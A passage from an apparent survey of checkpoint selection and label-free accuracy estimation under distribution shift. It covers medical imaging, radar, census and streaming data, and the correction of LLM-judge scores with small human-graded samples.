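After a full run, choosing a checkpoint by the score itself worked better than choosing by the loss. A few very confident mistakes can raise the loss while accuracy stays the same. With early stopping, choosing by the loss worked better on the tabular data. Validation accuracy can easily stay level for 20 epochs while a network is still improving, and these runs could last up to 20,000 epochs. A stopping rule that allowed more epochs without improvement might have narrowed the difference.

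Even an ideal method would fall somewhat short of the oracle here, because the oracle's score is the best of many on the same test set and so partly reflects luck. Apicella and colleagues found no criterion that was best for every loss function, measure and kind of data.

### What more validation questions buy

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked how much a larger validation set helps when fine-tuning language models. In 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points, which seems to leave plenty of room to gain from choosing a checkpoint well.

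One study compared three ways to choose a checkpoint. The first picks the checkpoint whose written answers are most often correct, and the second picks the one with the lowest validation loss. The third, checkpoint agreement, needs no labels. It finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints of the run, then picks the checkpoint that matches these answers most often.

To test these rules, the researchers fixed their procedure before training 12 new models on commonsense questions. They used either 32 or 1,024 validation questions to choose checkpoints, and measured accuracy on 4,000 other questions. All figures are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

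| Rule | Gain from using 1,024 questions instead of 32 | Difference from the final checkpoint, with 1,024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Checkpoint agreement | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Validation loss | 0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on 32 labelled questions gave a model about 0.8 points worse than the final checkpoint. With 1,024 labelled questions, the chosen model was little better than the final checkpoint. Choosing by agreement between checkpoints on 32 unlabelled questions gave a model only about 0.15 points worse than the final checkpoint.

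Small validation sets are unreliable for choosing a checkpoint because the differences in accuracy between checkpoints are smaller than the noise. Suppose two checkpoints are equally accurate, but on 10% of questions one is right and the other is wrong. The measured difference in their accuracy then has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points with 32 questions and 1 point with 1,024, so the checkpoint that scores best on 32 questions often does so by chance.

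Chang and colleagues also measured this luck directly. Using their earlier runs, they picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half of the test questions. That checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other half.

The validation questions in the commonsense test came from the same eight tasks as the test questions, so the good result for checkpoint agreement doesn't show that it would work under a large distribution shift. Checkpoints from one run can share mistakes, and scoring them by agreement with the most common answer would then favor the checkpoint that makes those mistakes most consistently.

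### Choosing by the shape of the features

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tried to choose a checkpoint for shifted data from source images alone. For each class, they link images that are close together in the network's feature space and calculate two properties of the resulting graph. The first, which they call a torsion proxy, is

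τ = log(product of the nonzero eigenvalues of L)

where L is the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes which images are linked and how strongly. It is high when there are many alternative routes through the graph. The second property, curvature, is high when linked images have similar sets of neighbours. The researchers expect robust networks to have low torsion and high curvature, and they combine the two in a GeoScore.

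They applied all three measures to checkpoints of a network trained on CIFAR-10:

| How the checkpoint was chosen | Epoch | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle with target labels | 199 | 89.75% |
| Torsion | 199 | 89.75% |
| GeoScore | 160 | 86.25% |
| Curvature | 60 | 71.25% |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest curvature gave a target accuracy 18.5 points below that of the best checkpoint, even though curvature's rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.68. The choice depends only on which checkpoint has the highest value, so one misleading value can cause a bad choice even when the measure correlates with accuracy over the whole run.

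Torsion matched the oracle, but epoch 199 appears to have been the end of the run, so keeping the final checkpoint would have worked just as well. A much simpler measure, the size of the feature vectors, also correlated slightly more strongly with target accuracy (−0.91) than torsion did (−0.88). On distorted pictures from another collection, the best checkpoint, at epoch 40, scored 33.0%. Selecting by any of the three measures gave a checkpoint within 0.6 points of that score.

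The CIFAR-10 results don't support Hazratian and Zia's description of this kind of selection as reliable. Someone without target labels could not have known that torsion was a better guide than curvature.

Wen and colleagues had little success with similar measures on OLMo3. They calculated how complex the model's activations and gradients were at each checkpoint, and for each measure picked the layer that correlated best with accuracy on their tests. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers treated the same way reached 0.4. The same measure could also have a strong positive correlation in one layer and a strong negative correlation in another.

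### Retrieved images as a validation set

A developer with very few labelled images may need all of them for training, leaving none for validation. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on 16 labelled images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used about 50 more per class, retrieved from a large web collection, for validation. The retrieved images are noisy, and those for "lemon" included a yellow umbrella.

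Neither set of images is enough on its own to choose a good checkpoint. Accuracy on the training images kept rising, which favours the last epoch, while accuracy on the retrieved images fell as the network adapted to ImageNet, which favours not fine-tuning. An oracle with test labels would have chosen a checkpoint between epochs 3 and 7.

Wang and colleagues therefore combine the two. For each checkpoint, let g be its training accuracy minus the lowest training accuracy in the run, and let r be the same difference for the retrieved images. The score is

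gF1 = 2gr / (g + r)

Suppose training accuracy is 70% at the start of a run, 90% in the middle and 100% at the end, while accuracy on retrieved images is 60%, 57% and 50% at the same points. The middle checkpoint has g = 20 and r = 7, which gives a score of about 10.4. The first checkpoint scores zero because its g is 0, and the last scores zero because its r is 0.

In the experiment, choosing a checkpoint by this score gave epoch 3, which averaged 60.9% accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 59.3% for the last checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy on ImageNet's own labelled test images gave 60.7%, so ordinary held-out accuracy was almost as good a guide when labels were available.

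Under this formula, the first and last checkpoints score zero whenever training accuracy only rises and retrieved accuracy only falls, so the method always chooses a checkpoint in between. This explains its success in fine-tuning on a handful of images, where the network soon overfits. But the method would choose the wrong checkpoint in a run like Hazratian and Zia's, where the last one was the best.

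### Choosing a checkpoint in practice

When fine-tuning with a reasonable amount of data, keeping the last checkpoint of the planned run is a good default. Chang and colleagues could not show that choosing a checkpoint with even 1,024 labelled questions gave a better result. The default is unsafe when the later part of training is likely to damage the model, as in single-step adversarial training or fine-tuning on very few images. In those cases, the developer should test intermediate checkpoints under the conditions that matter.

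If hospital B can label some of its own images, it should compare a few checkpoints from well-separated points in training instead of all of them, since each extra checkpoint adds another chance of a high score by luck. With 400 labelled images and two checkpoints that differ on 10% of them, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a lead of less than about 3 points is no reason to prefer one checkpoint to the other. The hospital also needs fresh labelled images to measure the chosen checkpoint's accuracy, because the score that led to its selection is likely to be too high.

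A developer who needs a language model to have a particular ability should test the exact checkpoint they will deploy, because good scores at neighbouring checkpoints do not guarantee that this one has the ability.

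## Applied studies in medicine, radar and tabular data

Once a developer has chosen a checkpoint and released a model, its users need to know how accurate it is on their own data. Researchers have mostly tested label-free estimates of this accuracy on stored data with the labels hidden. They have used medical images, radar echoes, census records and customer data, but none of these studies followed a live system. An evaluation of a sepsis alarm already in use at hospitals did have labels, but it also relied on records of past patients.

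### A sepsis alarm that did worse than reported

Hundreds of US hospitals and health systems have used a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Researchers at Michigan Medicine then tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing was at most half of what Epic had reported.

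Part of the gap may come from the labels, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. A researcher quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Changing the definition of sepsis is a concept shift, which label-free methods cannot detect.

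The Michigan researchers also excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. An alarm that goes off after treatment has begun may be correct but is of little use, and counting it would make the model look better than it is. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) cited the result as a reason for external validation, which means testing a model on data other than its developer's.

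### Medical images from new equipment

In *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) tested several ways to estimate such a drop without labels. They used images of skin conditions, mammograms and the lymph-node tissue images in Camelyon17. The table gives average errors in percentage points over five training runs of one network. "Scaled" means after temperature scaling on source labels.

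| Shift | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | ATC, unscaled | ATC, scaled | Difference of confidences, scaled | Average confidence, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, one atlas to another | 37% | 51% | 35.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Mammograms, scanner 1 to 2 | 70% | 58% | 26.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Mammograms, scanner 1 to 3 | 70% | 68% | 22.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Mammograms, outside institution | 67% | 52% | 35.8 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 15.7 |
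| Tissue, new hospital | 99% | 85% | 12.9 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |

Without scaling, ATC's estimates were usually further off than assuming that accuracy stayed the same. With scaling, they were closer in every row except the one for scanner 3, where accuracy had barely changed. At the new hospital, the best estimate was about as accurate as one from labelling 50 random images, and ATC's was about as accurate as one from labelling 13.

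Lu and colleagues expect most commercial products will not give users the logits that temperature scaling normally uses. But the logarithms of the class probabilities work equally well, so a hospital needs only the full list of probabilities and some labelled source images.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found a case where scaling on source labels barely helped. They took 15 pretrained image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features, and left them unchanged. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder to recognize five types of white blood cell in one public collection of images. They then tested the classifiers on three other collections made with different equipment.

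On held-out source images, macro-F1 was between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other collections, it fell by 34% to 72%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.4 to 35 points. Scaling on source labels reduced the gap only to 32 points because the classifiers were already almost perfectly calibrated on source images. Scaling with target labels reduced it to 7 points.

The ranking of the encoders changed too. DinoBloom-L, which was designed for blood cells and had the best held-out score, came tenth of 15 on the collection where scores depended least on held-out performance, even though that collection was part of its pretraining data. The pretraining data also included the other two targets, so the test doesn't show how DinoBloom would do on images from equipment not represented in that data.

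### Estimates that depend on class proportions

Sharma and Tapadiva also looked for a label-free way to pick the best encoder. The most promising was the entropy of the average prediction. For each encoder, they averaged the predicted probabilities over all the target images and calculated

H = −Σ p̄_k ln p̄_k

where p̄_k is the average probability of cell type k. H is high when the predictions are spread evenly over the types and low when the classifier puts nearly every cell in one type, as a failing classifier often does.

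The next table shows the regret from choosing an encoder this way on the collection where DinoBloom-L came tenth. Regret is the macro-F1 of the best encoder minus that of the chosen one.

| Mix of cells in the target | Regret, highest entropy | Regret, best held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Similar to ordinary blood | 0.290 | 0.151 |
| Mostly neutrophils | 0.372 | 0.139 |
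| Few lymphocytes | 0.252 | 0.122 |

The rule was almost perfect on balanced data, but it did worse than held-out accuracy on every skewed mix. Suppose 80% of the cells are neutrophils and the other four types make up 5% each. A perfect classifier's predictions have an entropy of 0.78, while those of a classifier that assigns types evenly at random have an entropy of 1.61, so the rule picks the random one. Real blood is skewed in this way, so anyone who tested the rule only on equal numbers of each type would have chosen a rule that fails in the clinic. Rules based on agreement between encoders also did well on balanced data, with a regret of 0.051, but Sharma and Tapadiva did not test them on skewed data.

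A radar study succeeded with a similar assumption about class proportions. Radar detectors look for the echoes of ships or buoys among the echoes of waves, called sea clutter, which change with the weather. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a detector's error rate with the calculation used in Confidence Optimal Transport, which assigns labels in the same proportions as in training.

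Suppose half of the training echoes contain a target. In rough seas the detector reports a target in only 10% of echoes and is 99% confident in every answer. If half of the echoes still contain a target, at least 40% of its answers are wrong, yet average confidence gives an estimated error of 1%. The transport method has to relabel 40% of the echoes as targets, counts each as 0.99 of an error, and estimates an error of about 40%. Zang and colleagues prove that, if the class proportions have not changed, the transport method's estimate is at least half of the mismatch between predicted and true proportions.

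But if only 10% of the echoes now contain a target, the method will estimate an error of 40% even if the detector is right every time.

The researchers tested it on 71 recordings, each about a minute long, made by a radar on the Chinese coast over three days in November 2022. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested every detector on the other 70, which gave 560 estimates for each task. To stop the many easy recordings from dominating the result, they grouped the cases by true error rate and gave each group equal weight. These are the resulting average errors in points:

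| Method | Target or clutter | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Most of the transport method's individual errors were below 10 points. The confidence methods did worst when the detector did worst, as in the earlier benchmarks.

The advantage is large, but the conditions suited the method. Two of the targets were steel buoys that stayed in place, and the researchers added simulated echoes of another target themselves, so the class proportions probably changed little. Zang and colleagues state that they assume stable proportions, but they also describe the appearance of real targets as uncertain, which makes the assumption risky for a radar that monitors passing ships.

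### Recalibrating for a new population

Census records allow a much larger test, with naturally occurring changes in the data. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, used five yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting employment, in each of the 50 US states. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on labelled data from 2016, and estimated performance on data from 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. After they removed small datasets and models that did worse than chance, 959 combinations of dataset and model remained, with 36,557 batches.

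Their method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), assumes covariate shift and recalibrates the model for the new population. It first trains a separate classifier to tell old records from new ones. If this classifier gives an old record a probability h of being new, the record gets the weight

w = (n_old / n_new) × h / (1 − h)

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of records. PAPE then uses the weighted old records, whose labels are known, to learn how often the model's predictions at each confidence level should be right in the new population. Finally, it averages these corrected probabilities over the new records.

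In the earlier example, the classifier was always 80% confident, but its accuracy was 85% on sharp images and 60% on blurred ones. The share of sharp images fell from 80% at hospital A to 20% at hospital B. With equal numbers of images from each hospital, h is 0.8 for a blurred image and 0.2 for a sharp one, so the weights are 4 for blurred images and 0.25 for sharp ones. The recalibrated confidence is 0.8 × 0.25 × 85% + 0.2 × 4 × 60% = 65%, which is hospital B's true accuracy.

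Ordinary importance weighting would also give 65% here, but it tends to be noisier because it applies the weights directly to a limited number of right and wrong answers. When Białek and colleagues varied the batch size from 100 to 5,000 people in one California task, every method did worse on small batches, and importance weighting declined the most.

Across the study, PAPE had the lowest average error in estimating accuracy, F1 and AUROC. Białek and colleagues also prove that its error in estimating accuracy cannot exceed the calibration error that remains on the new data, although measuring that calibration error requires labels. Like importance weighting, PAPE fails under concept shift or when the old records contain nobody like some of the new people. The weights also become harder to estimate as the number of features grows, so success on census tables may not carry over to images.

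Confidence Optimal Transport, which worked well for radar, had an average error about 30% larger here than assuming no change. One likely reason is that it can be wrong even without a shift. Suppose 30% of people have a certain outcome and the records don't help identify them. A calibrated model predicts "no" for everyone with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. To match the known proportions, the method must relabel 30% of people as "yes", so it estimates the accuracy as 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%.

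Three of PAPE's four authors work for NannyML, which sells monitoring software and presents the method as a feature in its product manual (*Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation*), so the company benefits from the favourable result. Three of the same researchers were more cautious in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025). On synthetic data with covariate shift, plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, and the best choice was "heavily case-dependent".

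### A new population or broken data

Records can also change because the software that prepares them has failed. Suppose a music-streaming service predicts which customers will cancel, partly from how much they listen. If customers really listen less, more of them will cancel. But a database fault that replaces some customers' listening totals with zero only makes it look as if they have stopped listening, and they are no more likely to cancel than before.

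Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, simulated both changes in data from such a service. They compared importance weighting with a method that pairs each new record with an old one and copies its label. These are the average errors in the estimated F1 score, multiplied by 100:

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Pairing |
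|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Half of the records lost their listening data | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method worked only for the change it assumes. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues reproduce each change on old records whose labels are known. If the software's logs show that half of the new records lost their listening data, the tester deletes it from a random half of the old records and fills the gaps as the live software does. The tester then reweights the old records to match the new customers, using only features that the fault did not affect. The model's score on these altered records is the estimate. Repeating the test without one of the faults shows how much fixing that fault would help.

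In the streaming data with missing values, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for pairing and 13.5 for assuming no change. Across twelve other public datasets, the errors were 1.7 points for the combined method, 2.6 for importance weighting, 5.8 for pairing and 3.4 for assuming no change. On loan data with missing values, however, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1.

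The customer data were real, but the researchers introduced the faults and, in the main tests, gave the method an exact description of them. When they introduced four faults at once and described only some of them, the errors grew with each fault they left out. A company would have to find its own faults, and it could reproduce them only if its logs contained enough detail.

A simulated twelve-week run shows that the size of a change in the data is a poor guide to how much it harms the model. In week 6, a failed lookup removed profile data from many records, but repairing it would barely have improved the model. Correcting the payment data would have helped more. In week 12, replacing outdated listening data with current data would even have lowered the F1 score.

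### Alarms that only detect harm

Some users only need a warning when accuracy has dropped, not an estimate of it. An alarm that goes off whenever the inputs change would give too many warnings. Sharma and Tapadiva used the features of 11 blood-cell encoders to identify which of the four collections an image came from, with an average accuracy of 99.7%. How easily they could do this had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how far an encoder's score fell. Such an alarm would have gone off for every encoder, regardless of how far its score had fallen.

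A disagreement test checks for changes that affect predictions. The user trains several models that agree on most source images and counts how often they disagree on a batch of target images. To find the normal level of disagreement, the user repeats the count on many source batches of the same size and sets a threshold that few of them exceed.

A more sensitive version trains the extra models to disagree with the classifier on the batch, much like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic. The user must then repeat the training on source batches to see how much disagreement is normal.

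Suppose two fixed models disagree on 10% of source images, and hospital B checks images in batches of 100, with an alarm set at 16 or more disagreements. If the disagreement rate at hospital B is also 10%, about 4% of batches will trigger the alarm by chance. If the rate is really 20%, the alarm misses the change in about 13% of batches, and if it is 15%, in about 57%. With batches of 400 images and a threshold of 51, the false-alarm rate is still about 4%, but the alarm misses a rise to 15% in only about 9% of batches. Even at a 4% false-alarm rate, a hospital that checks one batch a week has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

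These rates apply to detecting increased disagreement, not harm. The extra models may disagree more on unfamiliar images while the classifier in use remains accurate. Disagreement also does not rise under concept shift or when the models share a new mistake. Zang and colleagues consider shared mistakes a particular risk for detectors with the same design and training data. The hospital can use source data to control how often the alarm goes off when nothing has changed, but it needs target labels to learn how often the alarm misses a real loss of accuracy.

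### Late and selective labels

In many applications the labels arrive eventually. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains, and of a loan default months after it made the loan. In Leest and colleagues' streaming example, each label came 37 days after the prediction. In week 8 of their run, the model's score fell sharply while the number of customers who cancelled nearly doubled, but the estimate did not show the fall. A company that relied on the estimate would have learned of the fall only when the labels arrived, more than five weeks later.

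Labels that arrive early can also be unrepresentative. A recent loan has a known outcome only if the customer has already repaid it or defaulted, and such loans may differ from the rest. Leest and colleagues therefore left the most recent part of their loan data out of the test.

The bias can be worse when the model's own predictions determine which cases get a label. Suppose hospital B's classifier flags 300 of 1,000 images as tumours and is right on 240 of them. It misses 70 tumours in the other 700 images, so its accuracy is 87% and it finds 77% of the tumours. If pathologists examine only flagged images, they will measure an accuracy of 80% and find no missed tumours, however many images they examine. To find missed tumours, they would also have to examine a random sample of the unflagged images.

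## Small labelled samples and automatic judges

A developer can correct a label-free estimate by labelling a small random sample of the target data. This is common with language models, because grading free-text answers by hand is slow. A second language model, the judge, marks every answer right or wrong, and people grade a small random sample to estimate the judge's error.

### Correcting the judge's score

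Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to make the correction. Let f be the judge's mark for an answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let Y be the correct mark. Since Y = f + (Y − f), accuracy is the average of f plus the average of Y − f. The first average needs no labels, so the developer can take it over a large number N of answers. The second comes from n answers that people have graded:

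estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

Suppose the judge approves 82% of 10,000 answers. People grade another 200 and find 158 right, while the judge approves 168 of the 200. The judge therefore overestimates accuracy by 5 points on this sample (84% against 79%), and subtracting those 5 points from 82% gives an estimate of 77%. The human grades alone would have given 79%. The judge adds information because it approved 84% of the 200 answers but only 82% of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly better than average.

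The 95% margin is

1.96 × √( var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N )

With N this large, nearly all of the margin comes from the first term, which depends on how much the judge's errors vary from answer to answer. If the judge approved 14 wrong answers and rejected 4 right ones, the margin is 4.2 points, compared with 5.6 for the human grades alone. Getting a 4.2-point margin without a judge would take about 370 human grades. Having the judge mark an unlimited number of answers would only reduce the margin to 4.1 points, but doubling the number of human grades would reduce it to about 3.0.

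Another judge might approve 33 wrong answers and reject 23 right ones. It would also overstate accuracy by 5 points, and the estimate would again be 77%, but the margin would be 7.3 points, so the developer would do better to ignore this judge.

Even then the estimate and its margin remain valid, because the correction removes the judge's bias on average. A judge that approved everything would score the model at 100% and overestimate its accuracy by 21 points on the graded sample. The corrected estimate would be 79%, the same as without a judge. A classifier's confidence can also replace the judge. If the confidence is the same for every image, as in the earlier example with sharp and blurred images, a labelled sample can correct it, but using it won't make the estimate more precise.

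*PPI++* (2023) gives the judge's contribution a weight between 0 (ignore the judge) and 1 (the formula above), so that a poor judge doesn't widen the margin. The best weight depends on how strongly the judge's marks correlate with the correct ones, which can be estimated from the graded sample. For the first judge, the best weight is about 0.78, which gives an estimate of 77.4% with a margin of 4.0 points. For the erratic judge, it is about 0.08, and the margin is 5.6 points, about the same as without a judge.

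Giving all of a judge's predictions the same weight can waste information if the judge is reliable on some questions and misleading on others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the reliable and misleading predictions cancel out, so the best overall weight is zero. Using only the half of the predictions that are positively correlated with the truth reduces the variance by up to 16%. The method must learn from the labels which predictions to keep.

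The graded answers must be a random sample of the target data. Suppose the judge overestimates accuracy by 1 point on short answers and 9 points on long ones, and short and long answers are equally common. If people grade only short answers because they take less time, the estimate is 81% when the true accuracy is 77%. Grading more short answers would narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Using labels from hospital A to estimate accuracy at hospital B would cause the same problem, except under the few kinds of shift that Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to cover. The judge must also be independent of the graded sample. If the developer adjusted the judge's instructions until it did well on those 200 answers, its errors would be smaller there than elsewhere.

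### How many labels a judge can save

New models are the hardest to evaluate because they may be better than any available judge. Without human grades, a weaker judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, model A 85% and model B 95%, and both models are right whenever the judge is. When a model is wrong, the judge is wrong too and gives the same answer. This happens on 15% of questions for A and 5% for B. A therefore agrees with the judge on 95% of questions and B on 85%, so treating the judge's answers as correct ranks A first.

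Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, once human grades correct such a judge's bias, how far it reduces the number of human grades needed depends on the correlation ρ between its marks and the correct ones. Even with unlimited judged answers, the weighted estimate is only as precise as one from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human grades alone. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with right-or-wrong marks from random samples. If the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model's answers, this factor is at most 2.

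A slightly simplified version of their proof starts by grouping the answers by the judge's verdict. Let b be the model's accuracy, and let r be the share of right answers in a group. Then 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance in correctness that remains once the verdict is known, and it equals the average of r(1 − r) divided by b(1 − b).

- Either r or 1 − r is at least one half, so r(1 − r) is at least half of the smaller of the two.
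- The average of the smaller one is the lowest error rate anyone can achieve when guessing from the verdict whether an answer is right.
- That error rate cannot be below 1 − b. Guessing that every answer is right gives an error rate of exactly 1 − b, and following the judge does no better, by assumption. If the judge is right at least half the time, reversing its verdicts does not help either.

The average of r(1 − r) is therefore at least (1 − b)/2, and so

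1 − ρ² ≥ [(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

The saving factor is then at most 2b, which is never more than 2.

For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge rejects all of its wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. The judge is also right 90% of the time. Its approvals are all correct, but half of its rejections, which cover 20% of the answers, are mistaken. The variance falls from 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, a factor of 1.8, which is the upper bound given by the proof. With this judge, 200 human grades give the same precision as 360 without it.

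A better judge can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. That could happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a strong model judges a weak one. But high agreement with people does not guarantee any saving. A judge that approved a random 90% of this model's answers would agree with the correct marks 82% of the time and have no bias, yet save no labels.

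In tests, the savings were usually below the theoretical limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings factor for models answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and for GPT-4 judging chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong marks, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a right-or-wrong mark increased the savings somewhat.

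### Modelling the judge's mistakes

Another approach is to estimate the judge's two error rates. In the example above, the first judge caught 28 of the 42 wrong answers (67%) and rejected 4 of the 158 right ones (2.5%). It rejected 18% of the 10,000 answers. The formula for class frequencies under label shift then gives the share of wrong answers as (18 − 2.5) / (66.7 − 2.5) = 24%, which puts the accuracy at 76%.

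The main weakness is the 67%, which comes from only 42 wrong answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make all the observed marks most likely. It restricts each error rate to a range, calculated from the human grades, that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. For the share of wrong answers caught, the range would be about 58% to 74%. The restriction makes the estimate less variable but can bias it if the true rate is outside the range.

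The method was tested on estimating the error rate of a small language model that classified toxic comments, and on estimating how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. The mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than with older methods. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It cut the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and 30% on the unsafe answers, with the largest gains when there were few human grades. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to about 43% more. The savings are useful, but the developer still needs a sample of roughly the same size.

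Shen and colleagues prove results only for fixed values of the judge's error rates, not for ranges calculated from the same grades as the estimate. If the fixed values are slightly wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data the developer collects, so the unrestricted method does better with enough labels.

Sometimes the developer only needs to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the limit is 30% wrong answers, the judge would reject 0.3 × 66.7% + 0.7 × 2.5% = 21.8% of answers from a model exactly at the limit. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a model with any rejection rate below about 21.1% would pass at the 5% significance level. With error rates estimated from 200 grades, the rejection rate must be below 17.8%. The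 model in the example narrowly fails because its rejection rate is 18%.

Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap". They acknowledge that their test detects acceptable models less often than prediction-powered inference does. With the same figures, prediction-powered inference would put the share of wrong answers below about 26.5% with 95% confidence, so the model would pass. However, their test shows which kind of mistake the judge makes, which helps in choosing a better judge.

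Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for later models assumes label shift, because the judge must catch the same share of every model's mistakes. Suppose a newer model gets 10% of answers wrong but makes more convincing mistakes, so the judge catches only half of them. With the old rates, the formula would give an estimate of 7.4% wrong. Grading a fresh sample of the new model's answers would avoid this error.

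### Estimates without grading the new answers

A developer with no human grades might try to correct a known fault in the judge, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this can make the judge worse. In one collection of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human quality scores, so removing the judge's preference for length removed useful information. In another collection, the method found 58% of the two best answers, as ranked by GPT-4, before the correction and 52% after it. The correction helped on a dataset where length was not a sign of quality. The developer needs some quality ratings to know which case applies.

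Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, without using a judge. They ask the model a question that takes two steps, then ask each step separately. For example, they asked which harbour contains the island where the Australian *Ninja Warrior* was filmed. The model answered "Sydney Harbour". Asked in steps, it named Cockatoo Island and then placed it in Sydney Harbour, so the two answers agreed.

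Agreement does not prove that an answer is right. When asked which place gets the most rain in the state where Sandy High School is, the model said "Coastal mountains" both with and without steps, but the expected answer was the Coast Range. A correct answer can also fail the check. The model correctly linked the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides to Greek mythology, but when it answered in steps, it named the region around the city instead.

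The rate of agreement therefore has to be converted into an accuracy. Bottman and colleagues tested twelve language models on four sets of questions. For each set, they fitted a straight line to the agreement rates and known accuracies of eleven models, then used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth. These are the errors in percentage points:

| Questions | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
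| HotpotQA | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| MuSiQue | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| StrategyQA | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| DROP | 4.7 | 13.1 |

The average error over all 48 predictions was 3.0 points, about the same as from grading 110 to 180 random answers, depending on the model's accuracy. Fitting the line to how often ten sampled answers to the same question agreed gave an average error of 4.6 points and required more computing.

The method needs no labels for the twelfth model's answers, but it needs the accuracies of the other eleven. All twelve models answered the same questions in this test, so the answer key used to grade the eleven could have graded the twelfth directly. The method would save labels if a line fitted on old questions also worked on new ones, but the test did not examine this. People had also written the two-step versions of the questions, but for five reasoning models, the researchers extracted the steps from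 the model's own reasoning. Agreement then helped to identify which answers were right, but the researchers did not use it to predict a whole model's accuracy.

### Calibrating one model with another

Training a language model to follow instructions tends to make it more accurate but overconfident, while the base model is usually better calibrated. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the base model's probabilities to correct those of the stronger model, without labels.

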